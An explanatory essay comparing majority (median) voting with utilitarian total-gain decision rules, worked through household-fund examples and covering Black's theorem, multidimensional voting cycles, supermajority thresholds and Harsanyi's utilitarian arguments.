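# Choosing by the Median Member or by the Total Gain: Two Rules for Collective Decisions

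## Two ways to choose between proposals

A group choosing one policy for all its members needs a rule for turning their separate wishes into a single decision. Social choice theory is the study of such rules. It began in eighteenth-century France, where Condorcet and Borda defended rival ways of counting votes, and became a formal discipline in the twentieth century, largely through the work of the economist Kenneth Arrow. Under one such rule, the median rule, the group adopts the option in the middle of its members' wishes, with half of them on either side. Under another, the total-gain rule, the group adds up how much each member would gain or lose from each proposal and picks the proposal with the largest sum.

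Majority voting leads naturally to the first rule, because under certain conditions the middle option wins every two-way vote (the median voter theorem). The second rule comes from utilitarianism, the moral theory that judges an action by the total well-being it produces. In *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, Manski (2024) points to commentary from the early 1800s onward on how majority voting relates to utilitarian welfare. The two rules are easy to confuse because both take everyone into account and they often lead to the same decision. A small example shows how they can differ.

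### Five households and a shared fund

Suppose five households pay equal amounts into a shared fund but disagree about how much each should pay. The amounts they want are 0, 1, 2, 4 and 13 units. A member's favourite point on a scale like this is their *position* (political scientists also say "ideal point"). The *median* is the middle position when the positions are listed in order, which here is 2. The *mean* is the sum of the positions divided by their number, which here is 20 divided by 5, or 4. The mean is higher than the median only because of the household that wants 13. If that household wanted 3, the median and the mean would both be 2. If it wanted 100, the median would still be 2, but the mean would be 21.4.

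Suppose the fund costs 2 units at present and someone proposes 4. The present arrangement is the *status quo*, which stays in force if the proposal fails. A member's *gain* is their utility, or level of well-being, under the proposal minus their utility under the status quo, so a household that loses has a negative gain. Gains depend on how much each household minds being away from its position. The list of positions doesn't include this, so the example needs an assumption.

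The simplest assumption is that a household's loss equals the distance between its position and the outcome. The household at 0 is 2 units from the status quo and would be 4 units from the proposal, so its gain is −2. Another assumption is that the loss equals the square of the distance. The same household's loss then rises from 4 to 16, so its gain is −12.

| Position | Gain, loss as distance | Gain, loss as squared distance |
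|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −12 |
| 1 | −2 | −8 |
| 2 | −2 | −4 |
| 4 | +2 | +4 |
| 13 | +2 | +40 |
| **Total** | **−2** | **+20** |

With plain distances, three households vote against the move and two vote for it, so the majority keeps the fund at 2. The total gain is −2, so the total-gain rule also keeps it there. With squared distances the vote is the same, but the total is +20, so the total-gain rule raises the fund to 4. Almost all of the gains come from the household at 13, whose loss falls from 121 to 81 as its distance from the fund falls from 11 to 9. On the squared assumption, those 2 units are worth ten times as much to it as the last 2 units are worth to the household at 4.

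No position changed between the two columns, so positions alone cannot fix the total gain.

Squaring is an artificial choice, but so is plain distance. Economists usually start from benefits and costs. *Provision With Taxation*, a section of an economics textbook, describes a neighbourhood that pays for a park through equal taxes. Each resident's benefit rises with the size of the park at a diminishing rate, while each resident's tax rises in proportion to the size. If each household's benefit grows with the square root of the payment, and is scaled to keep its favourite amount unchanged, the gains from moving from 2 to 4 are roughly −2, −0.83, −0.34, +0.34 and +2.22, which add up to −0.60. Both rules now keep the fund at 2, though the total-gain rule does so only narrowly.

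If the households could pick any amount, the total gain in this third version would be largest at about 2.57 units, which is neither the median nor the mean of their positions. The total-gain rule therefore differs from averaging what people ask for, although the two give the same result with squared losses. In the textbook's model, the vote selects the park size that suits the resident with the median valuation, while the efficient size depends on the average valuation, so the two sizes match only when the median and average valuations are equal.

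### What a vote leaves out

*Intensity* is how much a member stands to gain or lose, regardless of side. In the squared version, the households at 2 and 13 disagree about the move, and the one at 13 has ten times as much at stake. A yes-or-no vote records which side each household is on but not its intensity.

Social choice theorists describe this as a difference in information. *Ordinal* information is the order in which a member ranks the options. *Cardinal* information also includes how far apart the options are for that member. Majority rule needs only ordinal information. The total-gain rule needs cardinal information and an *interpersonal comparison*, which is a judgement that one member's gain is larger or smaller than another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the exact requirement, called unit comparability. We can add a different constant to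 each member's utility numbers without affecting the result, but we can multiply the numbers only if we use the same positive factor for everyone.

The household example shows why. Adding a constant to one household's utilities raises its utility under the proposal and under the status quo equally, so its gain, the difference between the two, doesn't change. Multiplying a household's utilities by a constant can reverse the decision. If the utility of the household at 13 is recorded in units ten times as large, its gain becomes +4 instead of +40, and the total falls from +20 to −16. The decision reverses, even though the household would vote the same way as before. The total gain is therefore meaningless unless some fact determines which scale is right. Arrow thought there was no such fact, because "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Amartya Sen replied that richer information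 may be legitimate for judging social welfare, as opposed to running an election.

Manski proved that a community can never infer from the vote which option has the higher total, assuming that utilities are comparable and run from 0 to 1, that everyone votes, that nobody is indifferent, and that a planner already knows how well off people are under the status quo. For example, if everyone is at 0.7 under the status quo and 60 percent vote for the proposal, those in favour must end up between 0.7 and 1, and those against between 0 and 0.7. Mean utility under the proposal therefore lies between 0.42 (60 percent at 0.7 and the rest at 0) and 0.88 (60 percent at 1 and the rest at 0.7). That range includes the status quo mean of 0.7, and Manski showed that it always does, whatever the vote.

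The vote still carries some information. If the planner wrongly keeps the status quo, the loss is at most 0.18, compared with up to 0.28 for wrongly adopting the proposal. A planner who wants to minimize the largest possible loss therefore keeps the status quo, even though 60 percent prefer the proposal. Manski shows that, in general, such a planner should adopt a proposal when its vote share exceeds the mean utility of the status quo, so a change should need more votes the better things already are. He knows of no existing voting procedure that works this way.

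### The sign of the median gain and the sign of the mean gain

When there are only two options, each rule follows the sign of an average of the members' gains. Majority rule follows the sign of the median, which is the middle gain when the gains are ordered from smallest to largest. If the number of members is odd and nobody is indifferent, the median is positive exactly when more than half of the gains are positive, meaning that a majority prefers the proposal. The total-gain rule follows the sign of the mean, which is the total divided by the number of members and so has the same sign as the total.

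For the households, the plain-distance version has a median gain of −2 and a mean gain of −0.4. In the squared version, the median gain is −4 and the mean gain is +4. As with positions, one very large value raises the mean but doesn't change the median. The disagreement between the rules depends on how lopsided the gains are, rather than the positions, because the positions are just as lopsided in the plain-distance version, where the rules agree.

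Manski credits this formulation to Pivato (2015), in *Condorcet meets Bentham*, and uses Pivato's word "concordant" for a population in which the two signs match. Pivato regarded concordance as a mild assumption and showed that it is very likely to hold in a large population if utilities arise from certain plausible random processes. Manski objects that the two rules have no connection at all without some restriction on the utilities. Both points can be true, and the disagreement is over which restrictions are believable.

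Eguia and Xefteris (2019), in *Social welfare with net utilities*, place the two rules in a single family. Each rule in the family raises the size of every member's gain to some power *r*, keeps its plus or minus sign, and adds up the results. Eguia and Xefteris prove that any rule satisfying certain standard conditions (for instance, that it makes no difference which member has which gain, or which option carries which label) takes this form for some positive *r*. At *r* = 1 it is the total-gain rule. As *r* shrinks towards 0, every gain counts as either +1 or −1, which gives majority rule. As *r* grows without limit, the single most affected member decides.

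On this view a community chooses how much intensity should count, and it could choose something in between. In the squared version of the fund, setting *r* to one half gives a sum of +0.03, nearly a tie. Any noticeably smaller power gives the majority's decision, and any larger power gives the total-gain decision. In the plain-distance version all five gains are the same size, so *r* makes no difference.

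### Median position, median gain, and the median voter's gain

The word "median" now applies to several things. The median position is a point on the scale of options, here 2 units. The median gain is the middle of the five gains in utility. The median voter is the household with the median position, and its gain is also an amount of utility. The median gain and the median voter's gain are different quantities, but they are easy to confuse in the squared version because both are −4.

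The median voter's gain and the median gain can easily differ. If we return to plain distances but the household at 2 cares ten times as much as the others, the gains from moving to 4 become −2, −2, −20, +2 and +2. The median voter's gain is −20, but the median gain is still −2.

Even the signs can differ. Miller (2014) explains why in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*. Preferences on a line are usually assumed to be single-peaked, meaning that a member likes options less the farther they are from the member's position in either direction. This assumption determines how a member ranks two options on the same side of the position, but not how the member ranks an option below it against one above it, because the member may mind shortfalls more than excesses, or the reverse.

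Suppose the fund costs 0 and the proposal is 4. The household at 1 badly needs the fund to exist, so it loses 6 per unit of shortfall but only 1 per unit of excess. The household at 2 is short of money, so it loses 1 per unit of shortfall and 2 per unit of excess. The other three lose 1 per unit in either direction. The gains, in order of position, are −4, +3, −2, +4 and +4, so the median gain is +3. The median voter opposes the proposal, but a majority of three to two supports it. Miller shows that this cannot happen with an odd number of voters who always prefer the nearer option, because the majority then has the same preference as the median voter between any two options.

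The median position can still win, but someone has to propose it. With the same preferences, a fund of 2 beats 0 by four votes to one and beats 4 by three votes to two. An economics teacher writing on the economics site Econlib (2013) discussed a textbook example in which five people want to spend $5, $100, $150, $160 and $700 on a party. The textbook's answer is $150, the median. The teacher asked who decides what the group votes on, since a vote between $5 and $160 cannot produce $150. Majority rule chooses between the two options put to a vote, whereas the median rule picks a point from the whole scale, so it takes an open agenda for majority voting to arrive at the median.

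The fund also raises questions we cannot answer by arithmetic. How common are communities like the squared version, where the two rules disagree, and how much does a community lose by following the wrong one? Should a household that would gain 40 have more say than a household that would lose 4, and if so, what do we tell the three households that end up worse off because the fifth had so much to gain? If declared gains decide the outcome, every household has a reason to exaggerate. Large communities mostly decide through delegates, who may not know their constituents' gains. And the households might prefer to agree on a rule before anyone has proposed anything, when none of them can tell which of them will be the one at 13.

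## Single-peaked preferences and the median voter theorem

In the household fund, a payment of 2 beat both 0 and 4 in two-way votes, although the median voter was on the losing side when the choice was between 0 and 4. The Scottish economist Duncan Black published the general explanation in 1948. He proved that the median position beats every rival whenever the members' preferences are what economists call single-peaked. The theorem doesn't imply that the median voter wins every vote, and it applies only to options along a single line.

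### Preferences along a line

In *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, Grossi (2021) gives the example of three friends who must choose a short, medium or long hike to go on together. The table below shows the friends' preferences, from best to worst, next to a second set that causes trouble. The names are added here for convenience.

| Friend | Single-peaked | Cyclic |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | long, medium, short | short, medium, long |
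| Ben | short, medium, long | medium, long, short |
| Cora | medium, short, long | long, short, medium |

Preferences are single-peaked if we can put the options in one order, the same for everybody, such that whenever option x lies between a member's favourite and option y, the member prefers x to y. The preferences in the middle column are single-peaked when the hikes are ordered by length. The medium hike beats the long one with the votes of Ben and Cora, and it beats the short one with the votes of Ann and Cora. It is therefore a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other option in a two-way majority vote.

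With the preferences in the last column, the short hike beats the medium one (Ann and Cora), the medium beats the long (Ann and Ben), and the long beats the short (Ben and Cora). This is a *Condorcet cycle*. Whichever hike the friends choose, two of them prefer the same alternative. If we order the hikes by length, Cora's preferences are not single-peaked, because she wants either a full day or a quick stroll and likes the medium hike least. No other order makes all three friends' preferences single-peaked. When three options stand in a line, a member with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle one last, and each of these hikes is somebody's last choice.

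Black expected single-peaked preferences in what he called "some important practical problems". Vlek (2009), in *Duncan Black*, says they seem natural for numerical questions such as the legal school-leaving age, but asks whether they're equally natural when the options are candidates. Majority preferences can be free of cycles even if a few voters' preferences aren't single-peaked. *Partial Single-Peakedness* describes simulations in which the political scientist Richard Niemi drew voters' rankings of three options at random. Cycles became less likely as the group grew and as a larger share of the rankings were single-peaked on a common order.

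### Black's theorem and its proof

Black imagined a committee that votes on a fixed list of motions, two at a time, with each member voting for the one they prefer. If the number of members is odd and their preferences are single-peaked, the median position is a Condorcet winner.

The proof starts with any rival option below the median. Every member whose position is at or above the median prefers the median to that rival, because the median is either their favourite or lies between the rival and their favourite. These members are more than half of the group by the definition of the median, so the rival loses. If the rival is above the median, the members at or below the median form the majority for the same reason. In the household fund, where the positions are 0, 1, 2, 4 and 13, the households at 2, 4 and 13 defeat any payment below 2, and those at 0, 1 and 2 defeat any payment above it.

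The proof uses nothing about how much anyone gains or loses, which is why the shape of the preference curves matters so little to the result. It also rules out cycles anywhere on the list, not only at the top. If we keep just three of the options and drop the rest, preferences over those three are still single-peaked, so one of the three beats the other two and the three can't form a cycle. Longer cycles always contain a cycle of three, at least when there are no ties, so they can't occur either. A committee can therefore hold its votes in any order and still end at the median motion, provided that someone has proposed it and that members vote for what they prefer. (They have no reason to do otherwise, since the median rule is strategy-proof.)

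With an even number of members, there are two middle positions. If the household at 13 leaves, the positions are 0, 1, 2 and 4, and a vote between 1 and 2 ends in a tie. No rival can defeat a payment from 1 to 2, because a rival on either side attracts at most half of the votes. Black's solution was to give the chair a casting vote, which has the same effect as counting the chair twice and makes the number of votes odd. If the household at 4 is the chair, the median of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 4 is 2. If the household at 0 is the chair, the median is 1.

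Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, points out that a casting vote gives up equal treatment of members. The usual alternative, keeping the status quo when there is a tie, gives up equal treatment of options.

### When the median voter loses

The theorem does not imply that the median voter decides every vote. Consider five members with positions 1, 4, 5, 5.5 and 9, who must choose between proposals of 3 and 7. If their preferences are single-peaked, the member at 1 prefers 3 and the member at 9 prefers 7. The other three have positions between the proposals, so their votes depend on how much they mind a shortfall compared with an excess.

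Suppose the member at 5 loses 2 for each unit of shortfall and 1 for each unit of excess. That member prefers 7, at a loss of 2, to 3, at a loss of 4. Suppose the member at 5.5 instead loses 1 for each unit of shortfall and 2 for each unit of excess. That member prefers 3, at a loss of 2.5, to 7, at a loss of 3. The member at 4 weighs shortfall and excess equally and prefers 3. So 3 wins with the votes of the members at 1, 4 and 5.5, and the median voter loses. All five have single-peaked preferences, and a proposal of 5 would still have beaten 7 by four votes to one and 3 by three votes to one, with the member at 4 indifferent between 3 and 5.

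If both proposals lie on the same side of the median, an outsider who knows only the positions can predict that the one nearer the median will win, by Black's argument. If they lie on opposite sides, the positions never settle the vote. Members at or beyond each proposal will vote for it, but neither group is a majority, and single-peakedness allows the members in between to vote either way.

*Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (Nakada and Yoshimura, 2026) uses this uncertainty to argue for the median. It shows that only the median rule meets three requirements. The rule's choice must never lose a majority vote to an option it rejected, however members feel about options other than their favourites. The rule must also ignore shifts in the most extreme positions, and it must never pick an option that everyone likes less than another. The requirement about extreme positions assumes that they should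 carry no extra weight, which someone who thinks the household at 13 has a strong claim wouldn't accept.

Two further conditions guarantee that the median voter's side does win.

The simpler one, which came up with the household fund, is that every member prefers whichever proposal is nearer. Any two proposals then have a midpoint, with everyone below it preferring the lower proposal and everyone above it preferring the higher one. The median voter is always on the larger side. With proposals of 3 and 6.9, for instance, the midpoint is 4.95, so the members at 5, 5.5 and 9 all vote for 6.9. (A proposal of exactly 7 would leave the member at 5 indifferent and the others split two against two.)

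Preferences meet the more general condition, *single-crossing*, if we can line up the members, rather than the options, so that for any two proposals, everyone who prefers the higher one stands to the right of everyone who prefers the lower one. The line then splits at a single point, so the middle member is always in the majority. Economists call this result the representative voter theorem and credit it to Paul Rothstein (1991). In the example with 3 and 7, the condition fails if we line members up by position, because the member at 5 wants the higher proposal while the member at 5.5 wants the lower one.

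Saporiti and Tohmé show with small examples in *Single-Crossing, Strategic Voting and the Median Choice Rule* that neither single-peakedness nor single-crossing implies the other. One example fits a vote on low, medium or high spending on public schools. A household without children ranks low first, then medium, then high. A household that relies on public schools ranks them in reverse. Between them is a household that will pay for a private school unless the public one is excellent, so it ranks low first, then high, then medium. Each level of spending is some household's last choice, so these preferences aren't single-peaked in any order. But they are single-crossing, and the low level, which the middle household likes best, beats each of the others in a majority vote.

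Saporiti and Tohmé give a more practical example, in which people who differ in productivity vote on a flat income tax and the government returns the revenue in equal payments to everyone. A person's preferences over tax rates can have more than one peak, depending on how the tax affects the amount people work. But if someone prefers the higher of two rates, everyone less productive does too, so the preferences are single-crossing and the person with median productivity decides. Gans and Smart (1996), in *Majority voting with single-crossing preferences*, show that several conditions earlier economists proposed for such problems are versions of single-crossing.

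The difference between the two conditions matters most when only a few options are on offer. In the example with 3 and 7, the members' favourites from the short list are 3, 3, 7, 3 and 7. The median of these is 3, so 3 wins. Black's theorem still holds for the list, but the member at 5 no longer has the median favourite. The decisive member can change from one list to the next with single-peaked preferences, but not with single-crossing preferences.

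### From voters to candidates

Black took the motions as given, but in an election candidates choose what to offer. According to a well-known argument, they will offer the median voter's preferred position. The economist Harold Hotelling developed the idea in 1929 for competing businesses. If customers go to the nearest shop, two shops on a street that each want the larger share of customers will end up side by side in the middle. Anthony Downs applied the idea to political parties in 1957.

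Suppose two candidates compete for the votes of the members at 1, 4, 5, 5.5 and 9. By Black's theorem, if one stands anywhere other than 5, the other can win by standing at 5, so both stand there. The voters then have no real choice, but they get the median position whoever wins.

The prediction that candidates will converge on the median voter's preferred policy requires much more than single-peaked preferences. There must be exactly two candidates, and they must care only about winning. They must know where the median is and be free to move there, and voters must believe them when they do. Everyone must vote and base their vote on that one issue.

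The argument fails with three candidates. If all three stand at the median of a large electorate, each gets about a third of the votes. One who moves slightly to the right then gets nearly half, while the other two share the rest. Party primaries also pull candidates away from the median voter, because they must first win over the median member of their own party. Voters may also care about something other than policy, such as trust. If each voter's extra trust in one candidate is worth 2 units of distance, that candidate can stand anywhere less than 2 units from the median and still beat a rival at the median.

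The evidence suggests that the median voter's influence on elected officials is often weak. Each US state elects two senators from the same body of voters, so if politicians converged on the median voter's position, the two would vote alike even when they belonged to different parties. Steven Levitt (1996) found that such pairs were only slightly more alike than senators paired at random. In India, Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo (2004) studied a law that reserved the leadership of a third of village councils for women. The voters were the same as before, but the councils' spending moved towards the public goods that women preferred, which shouldn't happen if every leader has to follow the median voter. However, Elisabeth Gerber and Jeffrey Lewis used Californian ballot data to estimate the median voter's position and found that it constrained elected officials in districts where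 voters were similar, and less so in mixed districts.

Convergence can also be undesirable. McMurray's *Polarization and pandering in common-interest elections* (2022) models voters who share a goal but disagree about which policy would achieve it. In this model, candidates who cater to centrist voters can lower everyone's welfare. Voters' positions are opinions about what works, so Black's theorem can identify the opinion that would win the vote without showing that it is correct.

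### Several issues at once

Most communities decide on more than one thing. Suppose three members must set spending on roads and on schools. Ann wants 10 units for each. Ben wants 14 for roads and 10 for schools, and Cora wants 10 for roads and 14 for schools. Each prefers whichever budget is closer to their own, measured by straight-line distance on a graph with roads on one axis and schools on the other.

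If they vote on roads and schools separately, the medians give (10, 10), which is what Ann wants. But Ben and Cora both prefer (11, 11), so it defeats (10, 10) when they vote on both budgets together. The table continues from there, with each proposal beating the one above it by two votes to one.

| Proposal (roads, schools) | Ann's distance | Ben's distance | Cora's distance | Who votes for it |
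|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | 0 | 4 | 4 | |
| (11, 11) | 1.41 | 3.16 | 3.16 | Ben, Cora |
| (12.9, 12.9) | 4.10 | 3.10 | 3.10 | Ben, Cora |
| (12.9, 7.2) | 4.03 | 3.01 | 7.39 | Ann, Ben |
| (7.2, 7.2) | 3.96 | 7.35 | 7.35 | Ann, Cora |

After four votes, all three members are worse off than at the start. They would then vote unanimously to return to (10, 10), and the sequence could begin again.

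Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that this is the normal situation. When preferences depend on distance and no option beats all the others, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. Norman Schofield extended the result to a much wider class of preferences in 1978, and Jeffrey Banks later corrected some of the proofs. Whoever controls the order of the votes can therefore steer the group almost anywhere, as long as members vote for whichever of the two proposals they prefer and don't look ahead.

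Exceptions require an unlikely symmetry, which Charles Plott described in 1967. Suppose the number of members is odd, preferences depend on distance, and exactly one member's position coincides with a certain policy. That policy beats every other only if the remaining members can be paired so that the two in each pair are on exactly opposite sides of it. If they cannot be paired this way, we can draw a line through the policy that leaves a majority on one side, and a small enough step towards that majority wins their votes. Even if the symmetry holds, a slight change in one member's position can break it. On a single issue, the median always meets this condition, because "opposite" only means above and below, and equal numbers of members are on either side of the median.

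Rubinstein (1980), in *Stability of Decision Systems under Majority Rule*, notes that many writers, particularly political scientists, took the lack of a stable outcome as a sign of majority rule's weakness. Miller, however, suggests that cycles may make majority rule less problematic as an institution, since they exist only because different majorities form on different questions, so no fixed group wins every time. He also describes a way to narrow down the outcomes. One option *covers* another if it beats it and everything it beats. Since all three members prefer (10, 10) to (7.2, 7.2), the first covers the second, and a group that ignored covered options would never settle on (7.2, 7.2). Some uncertainty would remain, but the worst results in McKelvey's sequences would be ruled out.

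Another response is to forbid packages and vote on each issue separately. This produces the median on every issue and makes the outcome predictable, provided that each member's view on one issue doesn't depend on the decision about another. Miller shows that in that case the result of issue-by-issue voting is the only possible Condorcet winner, but it may not be one. Suppose Ann wants the town to build a pool and a library, Ben wants only the pool, and Cora wants only the library. Ben and Cora each care more about stopping the project they dislike than about getting the one they like. Separate votes approve both projects by two to one, but Ben and Cora would rather have neither, so "neither" beats "both" by two to one. Miller calls this a coalition of minorities, and it wins only because intensity now affects how people vote on packages.

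The result also depends on how the decision is divided into issues. The economist Xianwen Shi and co-authors show that voting on different combinations of the same issues can raise welfare, and that it's often better to vote first on the total and then on the differences. In the example with roads and schools, the members want totals of 20, 24 and 24, with a median of 24. They want roads to exceed schools by 0, 4 and −4, with a median of 0. The outcome is therefore (12, 12) instead of (10, 10). If each member's loss is the square of the distance, the combined loss falls from 32 to 24. If the loss is the distance itself, it rises from 8 to about 8.5. Here too, the better choice depends on how much people mind being far from what they want.

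### Raising the bar to 64 percent

Instead of restricting what members can propose, a community could require a larger majority for change. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, prove that under certain conditions no proposal can win 64 percent of the votes against the favourite of the mean voter, an imaginary member whose position on each issue is the average of everyone's. This holds for any number of issues, so a 64 percent rule has a stable outcome even where McKelvey's theorem applies to simple majorities.

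They need one condition on preferences and another on how the positions are distributed. For any two proposals, a flat boundary must separate the members who prefer one from those who prefer the other. This boundary is a point when there is one issue, a straight line when there are two, and so on. Preferences that depend only on a proposal's distance from the member's own position satisfy this condition. The positions must also follow a *log-concave* distribution, which means that the logarithm of the density curves downwards everywhere. Bell curves are log-concave, and so is an even spread over a region without dents or holes, but the distribution of a population that forms separate camps is not.

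The proof uses a theorem by the mathematicians András Prékopa and Christer Borell, which implies that any flat cut through the mean of such a distribution leaves at least 1/e of the population, or about 37 percent, on each side. When a rival proposal challenges the mean voter's favourite, the rival's supporters all lie on the far side of a boundary from the mean voter, so they make up at most 63.2 percent, just under 64 percent. The limit can't be lower, because if positions on one issue thin out exponentially from zero, 63.2 percent of people are below the mean and would vote to reduce it.

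The household example shows why the distribution matters. The mean position is 4, and only three of the five households, or 60 percent, would vote for something lower. If the fifth household wanted 100, the mean would be 21.4, and four of the five, or 80 percent, would vote for something lower. A very small committee can't rely on the theorem, since two members out of three are 67 percent.

The drawback of the higher threshold is that it protects many positions besides the mean. If positions are evenly spread from 0 to 100, a status quo anywhere from 36 to 64 can survive every challenge. At 40, for example, 60 percent of the community would like to move up, but the rule would block the move.

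## Classical utilitarianism and the sum of gains

A median, with or without a 64 percent threshold, depends only on the members' positions. The total-gain rule also depends on how much each member would gain or lose, so its defenders have to explain what these gains and losses are and why a community should add them up. Utilitarian philosophers did so first. Twentieth-century economists then tried to derive the rule from assumptions about rational choice, and much of the argument since has been about putting different people's gains on one scale.

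### Happiness as a sum

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), defined the interest of a community as "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it". A government measure passes his test when it tends to add more to the community's happiness than it takes away, that is, when the total gain is positive.

This test compares doing something with not doing it, which causes problems when there are several options. Suppose one measure would add 3 units of happiness and another would add 5. Both pass if the alternative is to do nothing, so some readers conclude that Bentham required only more pleasure than pain, not as much pleasure as possible. Gustafsson (2018) argues in *Bentham’s Binary Form of Maximizing Utilitarianism* that Bentham was a maximizer throughout and compared the consequences of each act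 with those of not performing it. On this reading, if the better measure would otherwise go ahead, adopting the weaker one loses 2 units and fails the test.

Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, defines right conduct as whatever produces the greatest happiness, meaning the greatest surplus of pleasure over pain, counting everyone it affects. He acknowledged that this assumes we can weigh all pleasures and pains against one another, at least roughly, because maximizing a sum of things that have no common measure would be "a mathematical absurdity". John Stuart Mill made a similar point when Herbert Spencer objected that utilitarianism presupposes an equal right to happiness. Mill replied that the principle is only that equal amounts of happiness are equally desirable, whoever feels them, and that if there is any prior assumption, it is that arithmetic applies to happiness as it does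 to other quantities.

The slogan "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" is a poor summary of this theory, because the option that produces the most happiness may not be the one that makes the most people happier. In the squared version of the household fund, the total is higher at 4 units, but more households are happier at 2. Burns's *Happiness and Utility* traces Bentham's use of the phrase. Bentham called it a "fundamental axiom" in 1776, left it out of the *Principles*, and took it up again in later life as a radical democrat. In 1829 he decided to drop "the greatest number", arguing that if we count only the majority's feelings, the slogan could justify enslaving the Catholics of Great Britain or the Protestants of Ireland. Suppose 51 people each gain 1 unit by enslaving 49 others, who each lose 20. The majority are happier, but the total falls by 929.

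When the membership is fixed, the proposal with the largest total also has the largest average, but this may not hold if a proposal changes the membership. Seven households with 8 units each have a larger total than five with 10 each (56 against 50) but a smaller average. Sidgwick thought that utilitarians should prefer the larger total. He also noticed that utilitarianism gives no way to choose between distributions of the same total, and proposed adding a principle of equality. This principle would apply more often than one might think, because our estimates are so rough that two proposals will often seem to have the same total.

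### Why starting points drop out

W(x) is the sum of all members' utilities under proposal x, and W(s) is the sum under the status quo. The total gain from x is W(x) − W(s). Since W(s) is the same for every proposal, ranking proposals by total gain is the same as ranking them by total utility. That is why adding a constant to one household's utilities did not change the decision about the fund, although rescaling them could reverse it.

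The total-gain rule therefore cannot produce the cycles that can arise in majority voting on several issues. Each proposal has a single total gain, and a series of moves that each raise the total can never return to its starting point.

The rule also ignores how well off people already are, so a gain of 4 units counts the same for a member at 0 as for a member at 100. Prioritarians hold that a gain matters more the worse off the person is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a prioritarian rule that raises each person's welfare to a power between 0 and 1 before adding. With a power of one half, moving from 0 to 4 adds 2 to the total, and moving from 100 to 104 adds about 0.2. Adding a constant to one person's welfare under every option can change the decision, so applying this rule requires knowing people's levels of welfare as well as their gains.

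### Harsanyi's impartial observer

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed a way to derive utility numbers from choices between gambles. We give a person's best outcome the number 1 and the worst the number 0. Another outcome gets 0.7 if the person is indifferent between having it for certain and taking a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the best outcome and a 30 percent chance of the worst. If the person's preferences satisfy certain conditions, they always prefer the gamble with the higher average number, which economists call its expected utility.

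*Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* sets out these conditions on preferences. Preferences must be transitive. Mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others must not change which of the two is better (independence). However good or bad a prospect is, it must be possible to outweigh a small enough chance of it (continuity). The resulting utility numbers are cardinal, but where each person's 0 and 1 fall is a matter of convention.

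The economist John Harsanyi saw a way to use these numbers for social decisions. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, describe him as running against the tide at a time when most welfare economists left uncertainty out. His original argument, which takes up only a few lines in Harsanyi (1953), in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*, has four premises when we spell them out:

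1. A moral preference between policies is the one that a person would have with an equal chance of being any member of the community.
2. In imagining a member's place, this observer adopts that member's own likes and dislikes.
3. The observer's choices between gambles satisfy the expected utility conditions.
4. The observer can put the utilities of all the members on one scale.

Heath (1988) describes the equal chance of being any member and the use of other people's utility functions as the two stipulations that keep the observer's private interests out. With n members, each place has probability 1/n, so the expected utility of a policy is the average of the members' utilities. An observer facing the move from 2 to 4 in the household fund has a three-in-five chance of losing. The observer still wants the move on squared distances, because the gains average +4, but prefers to stay at 2 on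 plain distances, where they average −0.4.

In a passage that *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes, Harsanyi wrote that rational impartial preferences must follow "the arithmetical mean of the utilities of all individuals", which weights everyone equally, and that this requires no further ethical assumption. But assuming an equal chance of occupying each person's position is itself an ethical assumption. John Rawls, who also asked what people would choose without knowing their place in society, denied that they would have any basis for assigning equal probabilities and concluded that they would protect the worst-off position.

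The common scale is at least as hard to defend. To compare being a pianist who loses a finger with being a footballer who breaks a leg, the observer must somehow prefer one to the other while having the tastes of both. Harsanyi answered that tastes have causes, such as biology and upbringing, so someone who understood those causes could work out how it would feel to be anyone. If that's right, the comparison is a factual question, though nobody can yet answer it precisely.

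### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The second argument, from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, needs no imaginary observer. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, use a modern version with these premises:

1. Each member's preferences between gambles satisfy the expected utility conditions.
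2. The community's preferences between gambles satisfy them too.
3. If every member finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the community (the Pareto principle).

It follows that the community's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with no negative weights. Roughly, if all members are indifferent between two gambles, the community is too, by the Pareto principle, so its utility can depend only on theirs. For each member and for the community, the utility of an even chance of two options is the average of the two options' utilities. The function that takes the members' utilities to the community's must therefore preserve averages, and only weighted sums (plus a constant, which affects no choice) do so.

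The premises exclude more than they seem to, including majority rule. Suppose three proposals each give one member 5 and take 1 from each of the other two, with a different winner each time. A majority rejects every one of them. Yet a lottery that picks one of the three at random gives each member an expected gain of 1, so all three prefer the lottery to the status quo. A community that follows the majority on each proposal and obeys the expected utility conditions must reject the lottery, because it rejects every possible outcome. It then goes against a unanimous preference. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey prove a general result of this kind for the median of money-measured gains. The total-gain rule avoids this problem because it accepts each proposal, with a total of +3, and the lottery too.

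A defender of majority rule can answer that a community isn't a person and doesn't need consistent preferences about gambles. An example published by the economist Peter Diamond in 1967 lends some support to this reply. Suppose two people want the same indivisible thing. With equal weights, Harsanyi's theorem makes the community indifferent between giving it to one of them and tossing a coin, but most people think the coin is fairer. If they're right, the independence condition is doubtful for communities even if it is sound for individuals.

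The theorem also does not determine the weights. Its premises would still hold if one member had all the weight. We also cannot find the right weights by observing people's choices. In an example from Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, two groups of equal size face a change. In one group, 90 percent gain 1 unit and 10 percent lose 1. In the other, 30 percent gain 1 and 70 percent lose 1. The average gains are +0.8 and −0.4, which add up to +0.4. If we triple the second group's utilities, its average becomes −1.2 and the sum becomes −0.4. Everyone's choices stay the same, so we cannot use them to determine which sum is correct.

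### Do these utilities measure welfare?

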